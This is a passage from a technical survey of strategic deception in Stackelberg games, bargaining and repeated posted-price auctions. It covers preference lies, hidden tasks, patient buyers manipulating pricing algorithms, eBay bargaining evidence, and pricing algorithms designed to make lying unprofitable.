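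Here the attacker pretends that the game is zero-sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always do best by making the defender learn its own maximin strategy, which maximises the defender's worst-case utility. The defender could have calculated that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it learns nothing useful. If the maximin strategy guards every target some but not all of the time, pretending the game is zero-sum is an optimal lie. The fixed-pie lie is the equivalent in bargaining, because two sides with identical priorities can only divide a fixed total.

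The proof leaves out what the attacker loses by lying during the learning phase, on the grounds that learning is short and the result is used for a long time. It also assumes the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards. An attacker could sometimes gain even more by dropping it, but this would alert the defender.

In other Stackelberg games, the leader and follower may share some interests. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can still get far more by lying. Its example amounts to dividing a pie. The leader asks for a share $x$, and the follower either takes the remaining $1 - x$ or walks away to an alternative worth $\alpha$, in which case the leader gets nothing. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a leader who knows this takes 0.9. A follower who behaves as if its alternative were worth 0.99 gets 0.99 of the pie, and the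 leader gets 0.01. Here the follower lies about its reservation value rather than its priorities. Gratch and colleagues list this as a common tactic among human negotiators, but one that can leave the other side feeling abused.

A follower can also deceive a leader who never asks about preferences and learns only from its own results. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which each side has two actions. The first number in each cell is the leader's reward, and the second is the follower's.

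| | Follower plays $b_1$ | Follower plays $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays $a_1$ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays $a_2$ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

A myopic follower always plays $b_1$, which gives it the higher reward in both rows. The leader then earns 0.3 from $a_1$ and 0.2 from $a_2$, so it settles on $a_1$ and the follower gets 0.1. A manipulative follower answers $a_1$ with $b_2$. It gives up 0.05 of reward each time, but the leader now earns only 0.1 from $a_1$, so the leader switches to $a_2$ and the follower gets 1.

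In the general method, the follower chooses the pair of actions it likes best and answers each of the leader's other actions in the way that hurts the leader most. If this doesn't make the leader prefer its action in the chosen pair, the follower tries its next-best pair. In simulated games with five actions per side and random rewards, this raised the follower's average reward by about 0.22 when it knew all the rewards in advance. In a test where it had to learn the rewards from noisy observations, it gained about 0.3.

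To manipulate the game, the follower needs to know what the leader wants. Yu and Chen conclude that a follower who sees only its own rewards can't do this and does best by responding honestly and myopically. The fixed-pie lie also requires knowing the other side's priorities. A negotiator can therefore make deception harder by revealing less about its priorities, but this is difficult for an agent whose every offer shows what it wants.

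### Hidden and invented tasks

Agents can also lie about which tasks they have. Rosenschein and Zlotkin considered this in negotiations over who does which tasks, where an agent can hide a task or invent one.

Two couriers, A and B, work from the same depot. Each has one parcel for a town 10 km to the north and another for a town 10 km to the south. Alone, each would drive 40 km. If they cooperate, one can take both northern parcels and the other both southern parcels, so each drives 20 km.

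Suppose B hides its southern parcel. It now seems that A would drive 40 km alone and B only 20, and that cooperation would save 20 km in total. If they split this saving equally, A should bear the cost of 30 km and B the cost of 10. B offers to drive south while A drives north, and A pays B the cost of 10 km. B delivers the hidden parcel on its way and bears the cost of only 10 km, half of what it would have borne if honest. The lie helps B only if B drives south. If A insisted on taking that route, B would have to deliver the hidden parcel on a separate trip and would end up bearing the cost of 30 km.

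Inventing a task can help a courier when the two share the driving equally. Suppose the southern town is 20 km away and the northern town is still 10 km away. The round trips are 40 and 20 km long, so the courier who drives north should pay the other the cost of 10 km, and each then bears the cost of 30 km. If B claims to have another parcel for a village 20 km to the north, both trips appear to be 40 km long. B drives north without paying anything, turns back after 10 km and bears the cost of only 20 km, while A bears the cost of 40.

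Lies about parcels are easier to check than lies about preferences, because A can inspect a parcel but not a preference. If B invents a parcel, A can ask to see it or offer to make the delivery itself, and B will have nothing to hand over. A might also find a hidden parcel in B's van.

### Why consistency checks miss a consistent lie

An obvious defence is to look for contradictions. If an agent accepts a trade and later refuses the same trade from the same holdings, the assumption that it is greedy-rational is wrong. Such checks catch careless liars and honest agents who make mistakes, but a liar that answers every question according to one function $g$ passes all of them. Gan and colleagues observe that this liar's behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an honest agent whose preferences are given by $g$.

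Birmpas and colleagues prove that, in general Stackelberg games, having to be consistent doesn't limit how much a lying follower can gain. Let $M$ be the leader's maximin utility, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. A follower that didn't have to be consistent could pick almost any outcome and respond to each of the leader's other strategies in the way that is worst for the leader. None of those strategies would then seem to offer the leader more than $M$, so the chosen outcome would look best as long as it gave the leader at least $M$.

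These responses may not fit any real set of preferences, which could reveal the deception to a careful leader. The follower can avoid this by responding according to a complete set of fake payoffs. For every outcome that gives the leader at least $M$, Birmpas and colleagues show how to efficiently construct fake payoffs that make the outcome look optimal for the leader. Checking for consistency therefore doesn't reduce the outcomes the follower can choose from. The leader's only protection is the guarantee of $M$, much as the offering agent in a trade keeps at least its starting position.

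The theorem assumes that the liar knows the leader's payoffs and can claim any payoffs for itself. A leader with independent evidence about what followers want could rule out some lies. But such evidence doesn't help much against the most profitable lies, because they are also quite believable. Gan and colleagues call it very natural for an attacker to have zero-sum preferences, and the fixed-pie lie fits what many negotiators already expect.

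As a better test, Gratch and colleagues suggest offering the other side a different deal that should be worth the same to it if its claims are true. In the example with X and Y, B claims that its share is worth 51. A could offer it seven units of X and one of Y instead. By B's claimed values this is worth 52, so B should be happy to switch. Its true value to B is only 28, compared with 79 for the original deal, so B must either accept a large loss or refuse and expose the lie. A would lose only 1 by switching.

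ST-CR can't run such a test, because it proposes only trades that benefit the offering agent. As derived earlier, such offers never force a liar who shifts its priorities towards the offering agent's to accept a harmful trade. To test for this lie, the offering agent has to propose a trade that it would slightly regret. In the example with three goods, it could offer one unit of the first good for 2.5 units of the third. If the counterparty honestly shares its preferences and accepts, the offering agent loses 0.5 and the counterparty gains 0.5. The liar would lose 6.5 by accepting. A refusal is strong evidence of a lie, but not proof, since honest agents also make mistakes or demand a minimum gain.

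Gan and colleagues build the same idea into a policy, a rule that fixes in advance how the defender will use what it learns. In the example with one guard, a defender whose learned strategy is to guard each target half the time could instead guard the second one 49% of the time. An attacker who claims that both targets are worth 1 should then attack the second one. Keeping up the pretence earns the attacker about 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. The result of Birmpas and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to leaders who play whatever strategy looks best against the preferences they have learned.

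Gan and colleagues give an efficient way to calculate the defender's best policy in security games with a finite list of possible attackers. They compare what the defender gets from each type of attacker with what it would get if that attacker were honest, and judge the policy by the worst result. The best policy also makes honesty optimal for every type on the list. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, a defender that ignored manipulation lost very little. When the list also included a zero-sum attacker, the others could gain by imitating it, and a defender that ignored manipulation did much worse than one with the best policy. The best policy sometimes got the defender almost as much as it would have got from honest attackers. But the defender has to know the list, and calculating the best policy is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

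More interaction doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who meet repeatedly and both plan for the long term. One knows the game exactly, while the other has only partial information about it. Each player chooses a learning algorithm, and in equilibrium neither would gain by switching to a different one. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player does as well as if it could commit to its best strategy against a follower who responds myopically. In some cases, no equilibrium lets the less informed player do as well as it could by committing in the same way. Either it never learns enough about the game, or it learns but can't fully use the knowledge, because the informed player would then switch to an algorithm that kept it from learning.

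Ananthakrishnan and colleagues argue that earlier, more optimistic results depended on at least one side not being fully rational, usually because it responded myopically. Their negative result requires one player to know the game perfectly. When both players start with some uncertainty, the less informed one sometimes does better, because the structure of the game can let it learn faster.

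## Patient counterparties that refuse good offers

In the earlier example of two goods that are valuable only as a pair, a greedy agent 1 accepts 4.01 for something it values at 4, leaving agent 2 almost the whole surplus of 6. Selling makes sense if 4.01 is the last offer agent 1 will get, but if there is another round, a patient agent 1 can refuse and hold out for more.

### What a patient responder can demand

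*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two agents that take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. An agent that refuses a proposal makes the next one, but each round of delay makes the pie worth less to both. Each agent knows how patient the other is.

A short calculation gives the result when both have the same discount factor $\delta$. Suppose that whoever makes the proposal can get a share $x$. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets $x$ then, which is worth $\delta x$ now. It therefore refuses any share below $\delta x$, and the proposer offers exactly that much. The two shares add up to 1, so

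$$x + \delta x = 1, \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 53%, and the responder refuses any share below 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. In the example with two goods, agent 1 would refuse any price below 6.84.

If the proposer's discount factor is $\delta_1$ and the responder's is $\delta_2$, the first proposer gets

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

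Rubinstein proves that this is the only possible division when both agents plan ahead at every stage and make no empty threats. The following shares come from the formula, with the proposer's discount factor set to 0.9.

| Responder's discount factor | Responder's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

A responder with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the present offer, so it behaves like a greedy-rational agent and gets nothing. The other responders never refuse an offer in this model, because the proposer works out the least they would accept and offers that.

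Rubinstein also considers agents who pay a fixed cost for every round of bargaining. If the first proposer's cost is lower than the responder's, the proposer gets the whole pie, however small the difference. If the proposer's cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the responder's cost.

People don't follow the formula closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. Its best-fitting model included a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

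In Rubinstein's model, the responder's power comes from its turn to propose. A buyer who can only accept or refuse posted prices has no such turn, and a short original argument shows that patience gains it nothing if the seller knows its value. Suppose the seller makes every offer, and let $m$ be the most the buyer can gain in the next round. The buyer accepts any offer that gives it more than $\delta m$, where $\delta$ is its discount factor, so the seller never needs to give it more than that. The same is true in every round, so $m$ can't exceed $\delta m$. If $\delta$ is below 1, $m$ must be zero, however patient the buyer is.

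Sellers usually don't know what a good is worth to the buyer. If a seller uses the buyer's answers to find out, a patient buyer can gain by refusing good offers.

### Teaching a pricing algorithm to charge less

Amin and colleagues study this problem in online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an automatic exchange auctions the advertising space on it. Many auctions have only one bidder, who in effect faces a take-it-or-leave-it price. The same advertiser may want thousands of spaces a day, so the seller has many chances to learn from which prices it accepts or refuses.

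A no-regret algorithm is an obvious tool for setting prices. Regret, in the ordinary sense, is how much less the algorithm earned than the best single price would have earned against the same answers. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. If a truthful buyer always values the good at $v$, such an algorithm ends up charging close to $v$ in nearly every round.

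A patient buyer can exploit this by accepting only prices below some small amount. Higher prices then earn nothing, so the algorithm settles on a low one. In an original example, the good is worth 1 to the buyer in each of 10,000 rounds. The seller tries each price from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, for ten rounds, then charges the highest-earning price for the remaining 9,900 rounds.

| | Truthful buyer | Buyer who accepts only 0.1 |
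|---|---|---|
| Price after the trials | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Seller's revenue | 9,955 | 991 |
| Revenue of the best fixed price against the same answers | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary regret | 45 | 9 |
| Loss compared with charging a truthful buyer 1.0 | 45 | 9,009 |
| Buyer's total surplus | 45 | 8,919 |

The buyer gives up a surplus of 36 during the trials and gains 8,910 afterwards. The seller loses about 90% of its revenue, yet its ordinary regret is lower than with the truthful buyer. The usual guarantee still holds, because 0.1 is the best price against a buyer who refuses every other price. Amin and colleagues point out that the deception also works faster against an algorithm with lower regret.

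Ordinary regret is misleading here because it treats the buyer's answers as fixed. The buyer refused high prices only to bring the price down. If the seller had committed to one price for all 10,000 rounds, the buyer would have gained nothing by refusing a good price.

Amin and colleagues therefore propose strategic regret, the revenue a seller loses against a strategic buyer compared with the best fixed price against a truthful one. If there are $T$ rounds and $p^*$ is the best fixed price for a seller who knows how the buyer's value $v$ varies, then

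$$\text{strategic regret} = T\,p^*\Pr[v \geq p^*] - \text{revenue against the buyer's best strategy}.$$

The second-to-last row of the table shows this quantity for the deceptive buyer, but only roughly, because that buyer could do slightly better by also accepting a few of the other trial prices, as long as 0.1 still earned the most.

Policy regret, an earlier measure, accounts for an opponent that reacts to the algorithm, but Amin and colleagues show that it doesn't capture this attack either. A buyer can decide in advance to refuse any price above a small amount. Because this rule doesn't react to the algorithm, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

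The analysis assumes that the seller announces its algorithm and that the buyer works out the best response. Real buyers may know much less, but Amin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that advertisers in search-engine auctions bid strategically and that sellers earn less as a result.

### How patient the buyer has to be

The trick works only if the buyer cares enough about later rounds. Amin and colleagues measure this with the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of the weights it gives to all the rounds:

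$$T_\gamma = \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_T.$$

If the weights shrink by a constant discount factor $\gamma$ and the game never ends, their sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The horizon is then 10 rounds for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 rounds for 0.99. A buyer who doesn't discount has a horizon of $T$, the full length of the game.

Suppose a good is worth 1 to the buyer in every round (another original example). The seller tries a price of 0.8 for ten rounds. If the buyer refuses all ten times, the price drops to 0.2 for ever, and otherwise it stays at 0.8. A buyer who always accepts gains 0.2 per round. A buyer who refuses during the trial gains nothing for ten rounds and 0.8 per round after that. In an endless game, refusing pays if

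$$\gamma^{10}\,\frac{0.8}{1-\gamma} > \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma},$$

which means that $\gamma^{10}$ must be more than a quarter, so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.87.

| Discount factor | Horizon | Gain from always accepting | Gain from refusing during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.87 | 7.7 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20.00 | 72.35 |

A buyer can gain by refusing without being unusually patient. At the break-even point, its horizon is less than eight rounds, which is shorter than the trial. A buyer who doesn't discount future rounds gains by refusing if the game has at least 14 rounds in total.

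Dropping the price after ten refusals is sensible if the buyer is honest. A buyer who values the good at 0.5 would refuse a price of 0.8 every time, and a lower price would let both sides gain. The seller can't tell this buyer from one who values the good at 1 and is waiting for a lower price.

The seller could extend the trial so that buyers lose more by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trial would have to last 138 rounds before buyers no longer gained by refusing, and honest buyers with lower values would get nothing in the meantime.

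### Why no algorithm avoids the loss

A better algorithm can reduce the loss, but only up to a point. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing algorithm there is a buyer, with values between 0 and 1, against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least

$$\frac{T_\gamma}{12}.$$

The proof turns the repeated game into a one-shot auction. The buyer reports a value, and a rule the seller has announced sets the price and the probability that the buyer gets the good. The rule must give every buyer a reason to report truthfully, and no truthful buyer may expect a loss.

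Such a rule can't extract nearly the full value from every buyer. Suppose one buyer values the good at 1/4 and another values it at 1/2, and let $R$ be the seller's expected revenue from the first. The first buyer pays at most 1/4 on average when it gets the good, so it must get the good with probability at least $4R$. If the second buyer also reported 1/4, it would gain at least $4R \times 1/2 - R = R$ on average, so the rule must leave it an expected surplus of at least $R$ when it reports truthfully. If this surplus is 1/6 or more, the seller falls short of the second buyer's full value by at least 1/6. If it is less, $R$ is below 1/6, and the seller falls short of the first buyer's value by more than 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

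Next, any algorithm for the repeated game can be turned into a one-shot auction. The buyer reports a value, and the seller simulates the whole game using the best strategy for a buyer with that value. The seller then picks one simulated round at random, with probability proportional to its discount weight, and applies that round's price and answer. A buyer who misreported its value would be following another buyer's strategy in the repeated game, which can't be better for it than its own, so it has no reason to lie. The auction is therefore valid and loses at least 1/12 on some buyer. Multiplying by the sum of the weights gives a loss of at least $T_\gamma/12$ in the repeated game.

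The seller counts all rounds equally, but it still can't make up the loss in later rounds that the buyer hardly cares about. Amin and colleagues show this by proving that the buyer's surplus would be at least as large without discounting. This isn't obvious, because a forward-looking buyer sometimes accepts a price above its value for the good. For example, a seller could charge 1 once and then give the good away for free to any buyer who paid. But the buyer pays before it gets the reward, so discounting reduces the reward more than the payment.

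Amin and colleagues describe their bound on the one-shot auction as loose. By this report's own calculation, the same argument with values of 1/2 and 1 gives a loss of at least 1/4, which would triple the bound for the repeated game. Against a buyer with a horizon of 100 rounds, the seller would then lose at least 25 in total, equal to a quarter of the good's highest possible value for each of those rounds.

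If the buyer doesn't discount future rounds, it considers the whole game when deciding whether to accept a price, and the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No algorithm is then no-regret in the strategic sense. The seller can still soon get a good estimate of how the buyer's value varies by posting random prices that don't depend on the buyer's earlier answers, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But if the seller planned to use this estimate to set later prices, the buyer would have a reason to lie. The seller can profit from learning only if the buyer is impatient, and some pricing algorithms exploit that impatience by learning slowly.

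### Is the seller better off ignoring the answers?

Strategic regret is a demanding standard because it compares the seller with one who already knows how the buyer's value varies. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, use an easier standard. Their seller knows how likely each buyer value is before the game starts, and the buyer's value stays fixed during the game. They ask whether a seller who adjusts its price to the buyer's answers can earn more than one who offers the best single-round price in every round.

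A seller who repeatedly faces the same strategic and patient buyer can't earn more by learning from the buyer's responses than by posting a fixed price every round. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem and describe it as a well-known result in the study of pricing. It is surprising because a buyer who refuses the fixed price once will refuse it every time, so the seller will keep posting a price that it knows will fail.

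In their example, the good is equally likely to be worth 8, 35 or 96 to the buyer. The best single price is 96, which sells a third of the time and earns an average of 32 per round. After a refusal, the seller knows the value is 8 or 35, so a price of 35 looks better. The table, calculated for this report, shows what this would earn over two rounds without discounting, assuming buyers accept when indifferent.

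| Seller's policy | Expected revenue, greedy buyer | Expected revenue, patient buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 96 in both rounds | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 96, then 35 after a refusal | 75.7 | 23.3 |
| 65.5 in both rounds, but 35 after a refusal | 55.3 | 55.3 |

Cutting the price after a refusal raises revenue by 18% if the buyer is greedy but loses almost two thirds of it if the buyer is patient, because a patient buyer who values the good at 96 refuses in the first round and pays 35 in the second. The seller can prevent this by charging less from the start, as in the last row. Compared with never cutting the price, this gains 35 whenever the value is 35 but loses 61 whenever the value is 96, so the seller would do better never to cut the price.

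A small change to the example makes learning worthwhile. Albert and colleagues suppose that the seller can only post prices of 22, 40 or 61. If the seller ignores the buyer's answers, its best policy is to mix 22 and 61 so that the average price is 35, which earns 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the seller can do better by asking 61 first, keeping that price if the buyer accepts, and switching to the mixture if the buyer refuses. This earns 26.2 per round, even against a patient buyer, because a buyer who values the good at 96 now gains 35 each time it pays 61, which is more than it would save from a lower price in the second round. But the seller still earns less than the 32 per round it could get by always charging 96, which the restricted prices rule out.

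The same reasoning applies to the wider class of leader-follower (Stackelberg) games from the previous section. The leader can benefit from learning about the follower if some types of follower respond differently from all the others to the leader's best fixed strategy, and if the leader would prefer another strategy against that group. The leader plays the fixed strategy in every round but the last, then switches if the follower has always responded as the group would. To imitate the group, other followers would have to act against their own interests in every earlier round, and with enough rounds they would lose more than they could gain from the switch.

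Pricing doesn't meet this condition. The best price typically equals what the item is worth to one type of buyer, so that buyer loses nothing by refusing. Albert and colleagues prove that if the followers' payoffs are random, the probability that the leader benefits from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible types grows, and they conclude that pricing is an anomaly. But payoffs in real negotiations aren't random, and haggling over a price is very close to the pricing case. Under Albert and colleagues' policy for the general case, the leader also doesn't use what it has learned until the final round, so the policy may add little to the leader's total payoff in a long game.

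These positive results also require the leader to keep its promises. If a leader can't commit, followers must worry about how it will use anything they reveal. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Albert and colleagues mention agents who deliberately produce less to avoid a more demanding schedule later. A buyer who accepts a high price takes a similar risk, because the seller may then ask for more.

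Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove the previous section's negative result for less informed players using two possible games. The less informed player gets the same payoffs in both, so it can't learn from its own payoffs which game it is in. The informed player prefers the outcome that the less informed player would choose in the first game, even when they are playing the second, so it always behaves as if they were playing the first.

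The less informed player can still fall short when it gets an outside hint about which game is being played. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct games where this happens for any level of hint accuracy short of certainty. The player can catch up if its outside information keeps getting more accurate, because the other player can't control that information. A seller facing a patient buyer might therefore do better relying on market data or sales to other customers than on the buyer's refusals.

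### Patience on eBay

The theory predicts that patient agents get better deals. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) tested this with eBay data in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. Sellers on eBay can invite buyers to make an offer below the listed price. The two sides then bargain in turns, with up to three offers each and 48 hours to answer each one. This is close to Rubinstein's game, except that the number of offers is limited and neither side knows what the good is worth to the other.

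The data cover 88 million listings, of which about 25 million received an offer. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined 40%. When a seller declined the first offer, the buyer made another one 37% of the time. Overall, 45% of the negotiations ended in a deal. In Rubinstein's model every negotiation ends with the first offer, so the delays and failures suggest that buyers and sellers often don't know each other's limits.

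Backus and colleagues had no direct measure of patience, so they counted buyers as patient if they chose the slowest and cheapest delivery option when a faster one was available. To compare prices across products, they divided each price by the average price of the same product in listings without bargaining.

For used goods, patient buyers paid 7.2 percentage points less, or 5.7 points less after accounting for each side's bargaining experience. For new goods, they paid 2.4 points less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard error for new goods was 3.2 points, so the estimate is also compatible with an effect as large as the one for used goods.

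Choosing slow delivery is a rough measure of patience. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, write only that these buyers "may indeed be more patient". Buyers who want to save a few dollars on postage may also care more about money and haggle harder. The comparison also leaves out failed negotiations, so it doesn't show how often patient buyers lost a deal by holding out. The evidence fits Rubinstein's prediction, but the delivery choice alone explains only about 0.05% of the variation in used-goods prices, so patience is at most a small part of why some buyers pay less than others.

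Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the same marketplace to study what happens when one side takes longer to reply. Because slow negotiators may differ from fast ones in other ways, the study used the time the same person had taken in an earlier negotiation over a different item. Fong and Waisman assume this reflects things unrelated to the present deal, such as how much time the person was spending online.

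When buyers took twice as long to make a counter-offer, sellers were 1.3 percentage points more likely to accept it and 2.1 points less likely to counter. When sellers took twice as long, the chance of a sale fell by 1.3 points, and the final price rose by 74 cents relative to the buyer's first offer. Delays by buyers had no such effect on the chance of a sale or the final price. Fong and Waisman suggest that a slow reply signals a strong position, since people who have a lot to gain from a deal tend to hurry. But they can't tell whether it signals patience or how much the person values the good.

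In a laboratory experiment, Chang and Kim found signs that some buyers refused an offer because they were optimistic that the next one would be better. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found that patience in negotiations between language models was associated with both a larger share of the surplus and more deals.

Refusing an offer takes time and effort, so people may act more like greedy counterparties when little is at stake. On eBay, buyers were more likely to pay the full asking price for goods listed for less than $50, and sellers were more likely to accept an offer on cheap goods without haggling. Backus and colleagues take this as evidence of a fixed cost of bargaining, as in the second version of Rubinstein's model.

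Even so, eBay users depart from greedy rationality in a way that patience doesn't easily explain. Greedy and patient agents should both be at least as willing to accept a more generous offer as a less generous one. But Backus and colleagues found that offers exactly halfway between the previous two were about 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the general trend would predict. People accepted these offers more often than slightly more generous ones. Backus and Tadelis note that this rewards extreme opening positions. If a good is listed at $100, the halfway point is $70 when the buyer opens at $40 and $60 when the buyer opens at $20. A seller who splits the difference can therefore end up with less because of an opening offer they refused.

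## Learning slowly so that lying does not pay

The seller's unavoidable loss depends on the buyer's horizon, not the length of the game, so a buyer with a ten-round horizon might cost the seller only a few sales' worth of revenue, even over a million rounds. Several pricing algorithms come close to this minimum loss by reacting so slowly that an impatient buyer hardly cares how its refusals change later prices.

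Suppose a refusal today would lower the price by 0.5 permanently, starting in 50 rounds (an original example). To a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9, that price cut is worth $0.5 \times 0.9^{50}/0.1$, or about 0.026, today, so the buyer would accept any price more than about 0.026 below its value for the good. If the cut started in the next round instead, it would be worth 4.5, and the buyer would refuse almost any offer to get it.

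### Cutting the price in small steps

The simplest slow algorithm is Monotone, which Amin and colleagues designed for a buyer whose value $v$ never changes. The price starts at 1, the highest possible value. After each refusal the seller multiplies it by a number $\beta$ slightly below 1, and once the buyer accepts, the price stays fixed. Amin and colleagues prove that a buyer who has started to accept does best to continue, so the buyer only has to decide when to start.

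A short original derivation shows why small steps discourage waiting. In a very long game, accepting the price $p$ from now on is worth $(v-p)/(1-\gamma)$, and waiting one more round is worth $\gamma(v-\beta p)/(1-\gamma)$. The buyer therefore starts to accept when

$$p \leq \frac{v}{1 + (1-\beta)\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)}.$$

If $\beta$ is close to 1, this is close to $v$. But small steps take longer to reach a price the buyer will accept. Amin and colleagues balance the two by setting $\beta = \sqrt{T}/(1+\sqrt{T})$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. The table, also an original calculation, shows the result for 10,000 rounds and a value of 0.5.

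| Buyer's discount factor | $\beta$ | Refusals | Final price | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.990 | 70 | 0.498 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 79 | 0.456 | 480 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 139 | 0.251 | 2,527 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 788 | 0.455 | 813 |

The general guarantee is that strategic regret is at most

$$\sqrt{T}\left(4vT_\gamma + 2v\log\frac{1}{v}\right) + v,$$

where $T_\gamma$ is the buyer's horizon. This comes to about 2,070 for a discount factor of 0.9. For 0.99 it exceeds 20,000, which is no help to a seller who could lose at most 5,000. The last row of the table uses a smaller step that Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, choose for a seller who knows how patient the buyer is. It cuts the loss by two thirds.

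### Exploring in phases

Amin and colleagues' other algorithm, Phased, handles a buyer whose value varies randomly from round to round. The seller chooses from a fixed list of prices and works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each phase, it tries every price a set number of times. For the rest of the phase, it charges the price that earned the most in those trials.

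The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because the seller ignores its answers then and bases the next phase on new trials. Lying during the trials can still benefit the buyer, but it has to refuse good offers often enough to change which price earned the most, and it has to do so again in every phase.

With five prices and one of the settings that Amin and colleagues allow, a phase of 1,024 rounds has 32 trials of each price, 160 in all. A phase of 65,536 rounds has 256 trials of each, so the share of rounds spent on trials falls from 16% to 2%. The additional trials make lying more expensive, and the seller still has most of the phase to use what it has learned.

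If the buyer's horizon grows as $T^c$, the regret of Phased grows roughly as $T^{\sqrt{c}}$ at its best setting, compared with $T^{c+1/2}$ for Monotone. The proof assumes that small changes in price don't change the probability of a sale much. Otherwise two nearly equal prices could earn the seller very different amounts while the buyer hardly cared which one it paid, so a slight motive to lie could cost the seller a lot.

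### Making the buyer repeat its refusals

Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that no algorithm of the Monotone type can do much better than Monotone. Whatever sequence of falling prices the seller chooses, it loses at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{T-\sqrt{T}}$ against some buyer, even if all buyers are truthful. If the seller lowers the price in small steps, it loses more rounds to refusals, but larger steps overshoot and leave the price too low for the rest of the game.

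If the buyer answers truthfully, binary search learns much faster, but a single false refusal can make it permanently rule out the buyer's true value. Mohri and Muñoz Medina keep the fast search but penalize each refusal by having the seller offer the same price for $r$ more rounds before lowering it.

They apply this to a search method by Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton, which raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses. It then returns to the last accepted price and squares the step size, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and so on. This suits a seller because a refusal loses a whole sale, while a price slightly below what the buyer would pay loses only the difference. The method needs at most five refusals in 10,000 rounds.

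With the repeated offers, a buyer refuses a price $p$ below its value only if

$$v - p < \frac{\gamma^r}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^r)}\,(\delta_l + \gamma\,\delta_r),$$

where $\delta_l$ is the furthest the price could fall after the refusal and $\delta_r$ is the next increase if the buyer accepts. Neither can exceed one half. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 80 repetitions, the buyer lies only about prices within 0.002 of its value. In the example with 10,000 rounds and a value of 0.5, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's formula then limits the seller's loss to 226, less than half of what Monotone loses.

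The seller needs an upper limit on the discount factor to choose $r$. In simulations where the seller didn't know it, Mohri and Muñoz Medina set $r$ to $\log T$ and still found far lower regret than with Monotone. But the simulated buyers could lie only by imitating a truthful buyer with a lower value, so the tests didn't include every possible deception.

### When nobody knows how long the game will last

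The penalised search also requires the number of rounds, which an advertising exchange often doesn't know. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) considers algorithms that can lower the price twice below the opening price and never go back above a price once they have moved below it. It shows that if such an algorithm doesn't depend on the length of the game, some buyer can make the seller lose a fixed share of its revenue, however often the seller repeats its offers.

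That buyer's value is only just above the opening price, so the buyer gives up almost nothing by refusing, and the lower price then lasts forever. A seller who knows when the game ends can repeat its offers often enough to make such cases harmless.

Drutsa analyses two ways around this. The PRRFES algorithm, from Drutsa's earlier work, also repeats refused prices, but it can later return to higher ones. After the repetitions it charges the last accepted price for a long stretch in which the answers have no effect, and then searches upwards again. With a common setting for the number of repetitions $r$, its regret is at most

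$$(rv + 4)(\log_2\log_2 T + 2).$$

For a discount factor of 0.95, this setting requires 72 repetitions. By an original calculation, the bound for a buyer with a value of 1 is then 436 for 10,000 rounds and only 480 for a million. Drutsa also shows that 59 repetitions would be enough for this kind of guarantee.

Some buyers may be confused when a price goes up after they refuse a lower one. Drutsa's new algorithm therefore starts at zero and never lowers its price. Its regret grows at the same rate, although the proof holds only for discount factors above about 0.62.

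### Delaying the reaction to every answer

All these algorithms are specific to pricing. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns the principle into a general method for a learner who repeatedly moves first against the same counterparty. The learner waits $D$ rounds before using an answer, and uses a search method that still works if the answers are slightly wrong.

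Suppose the counterparty's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1. A lie today can't affect the learner's next $D-1$ moves. Everything from round $D$ onwards is worth at most

$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

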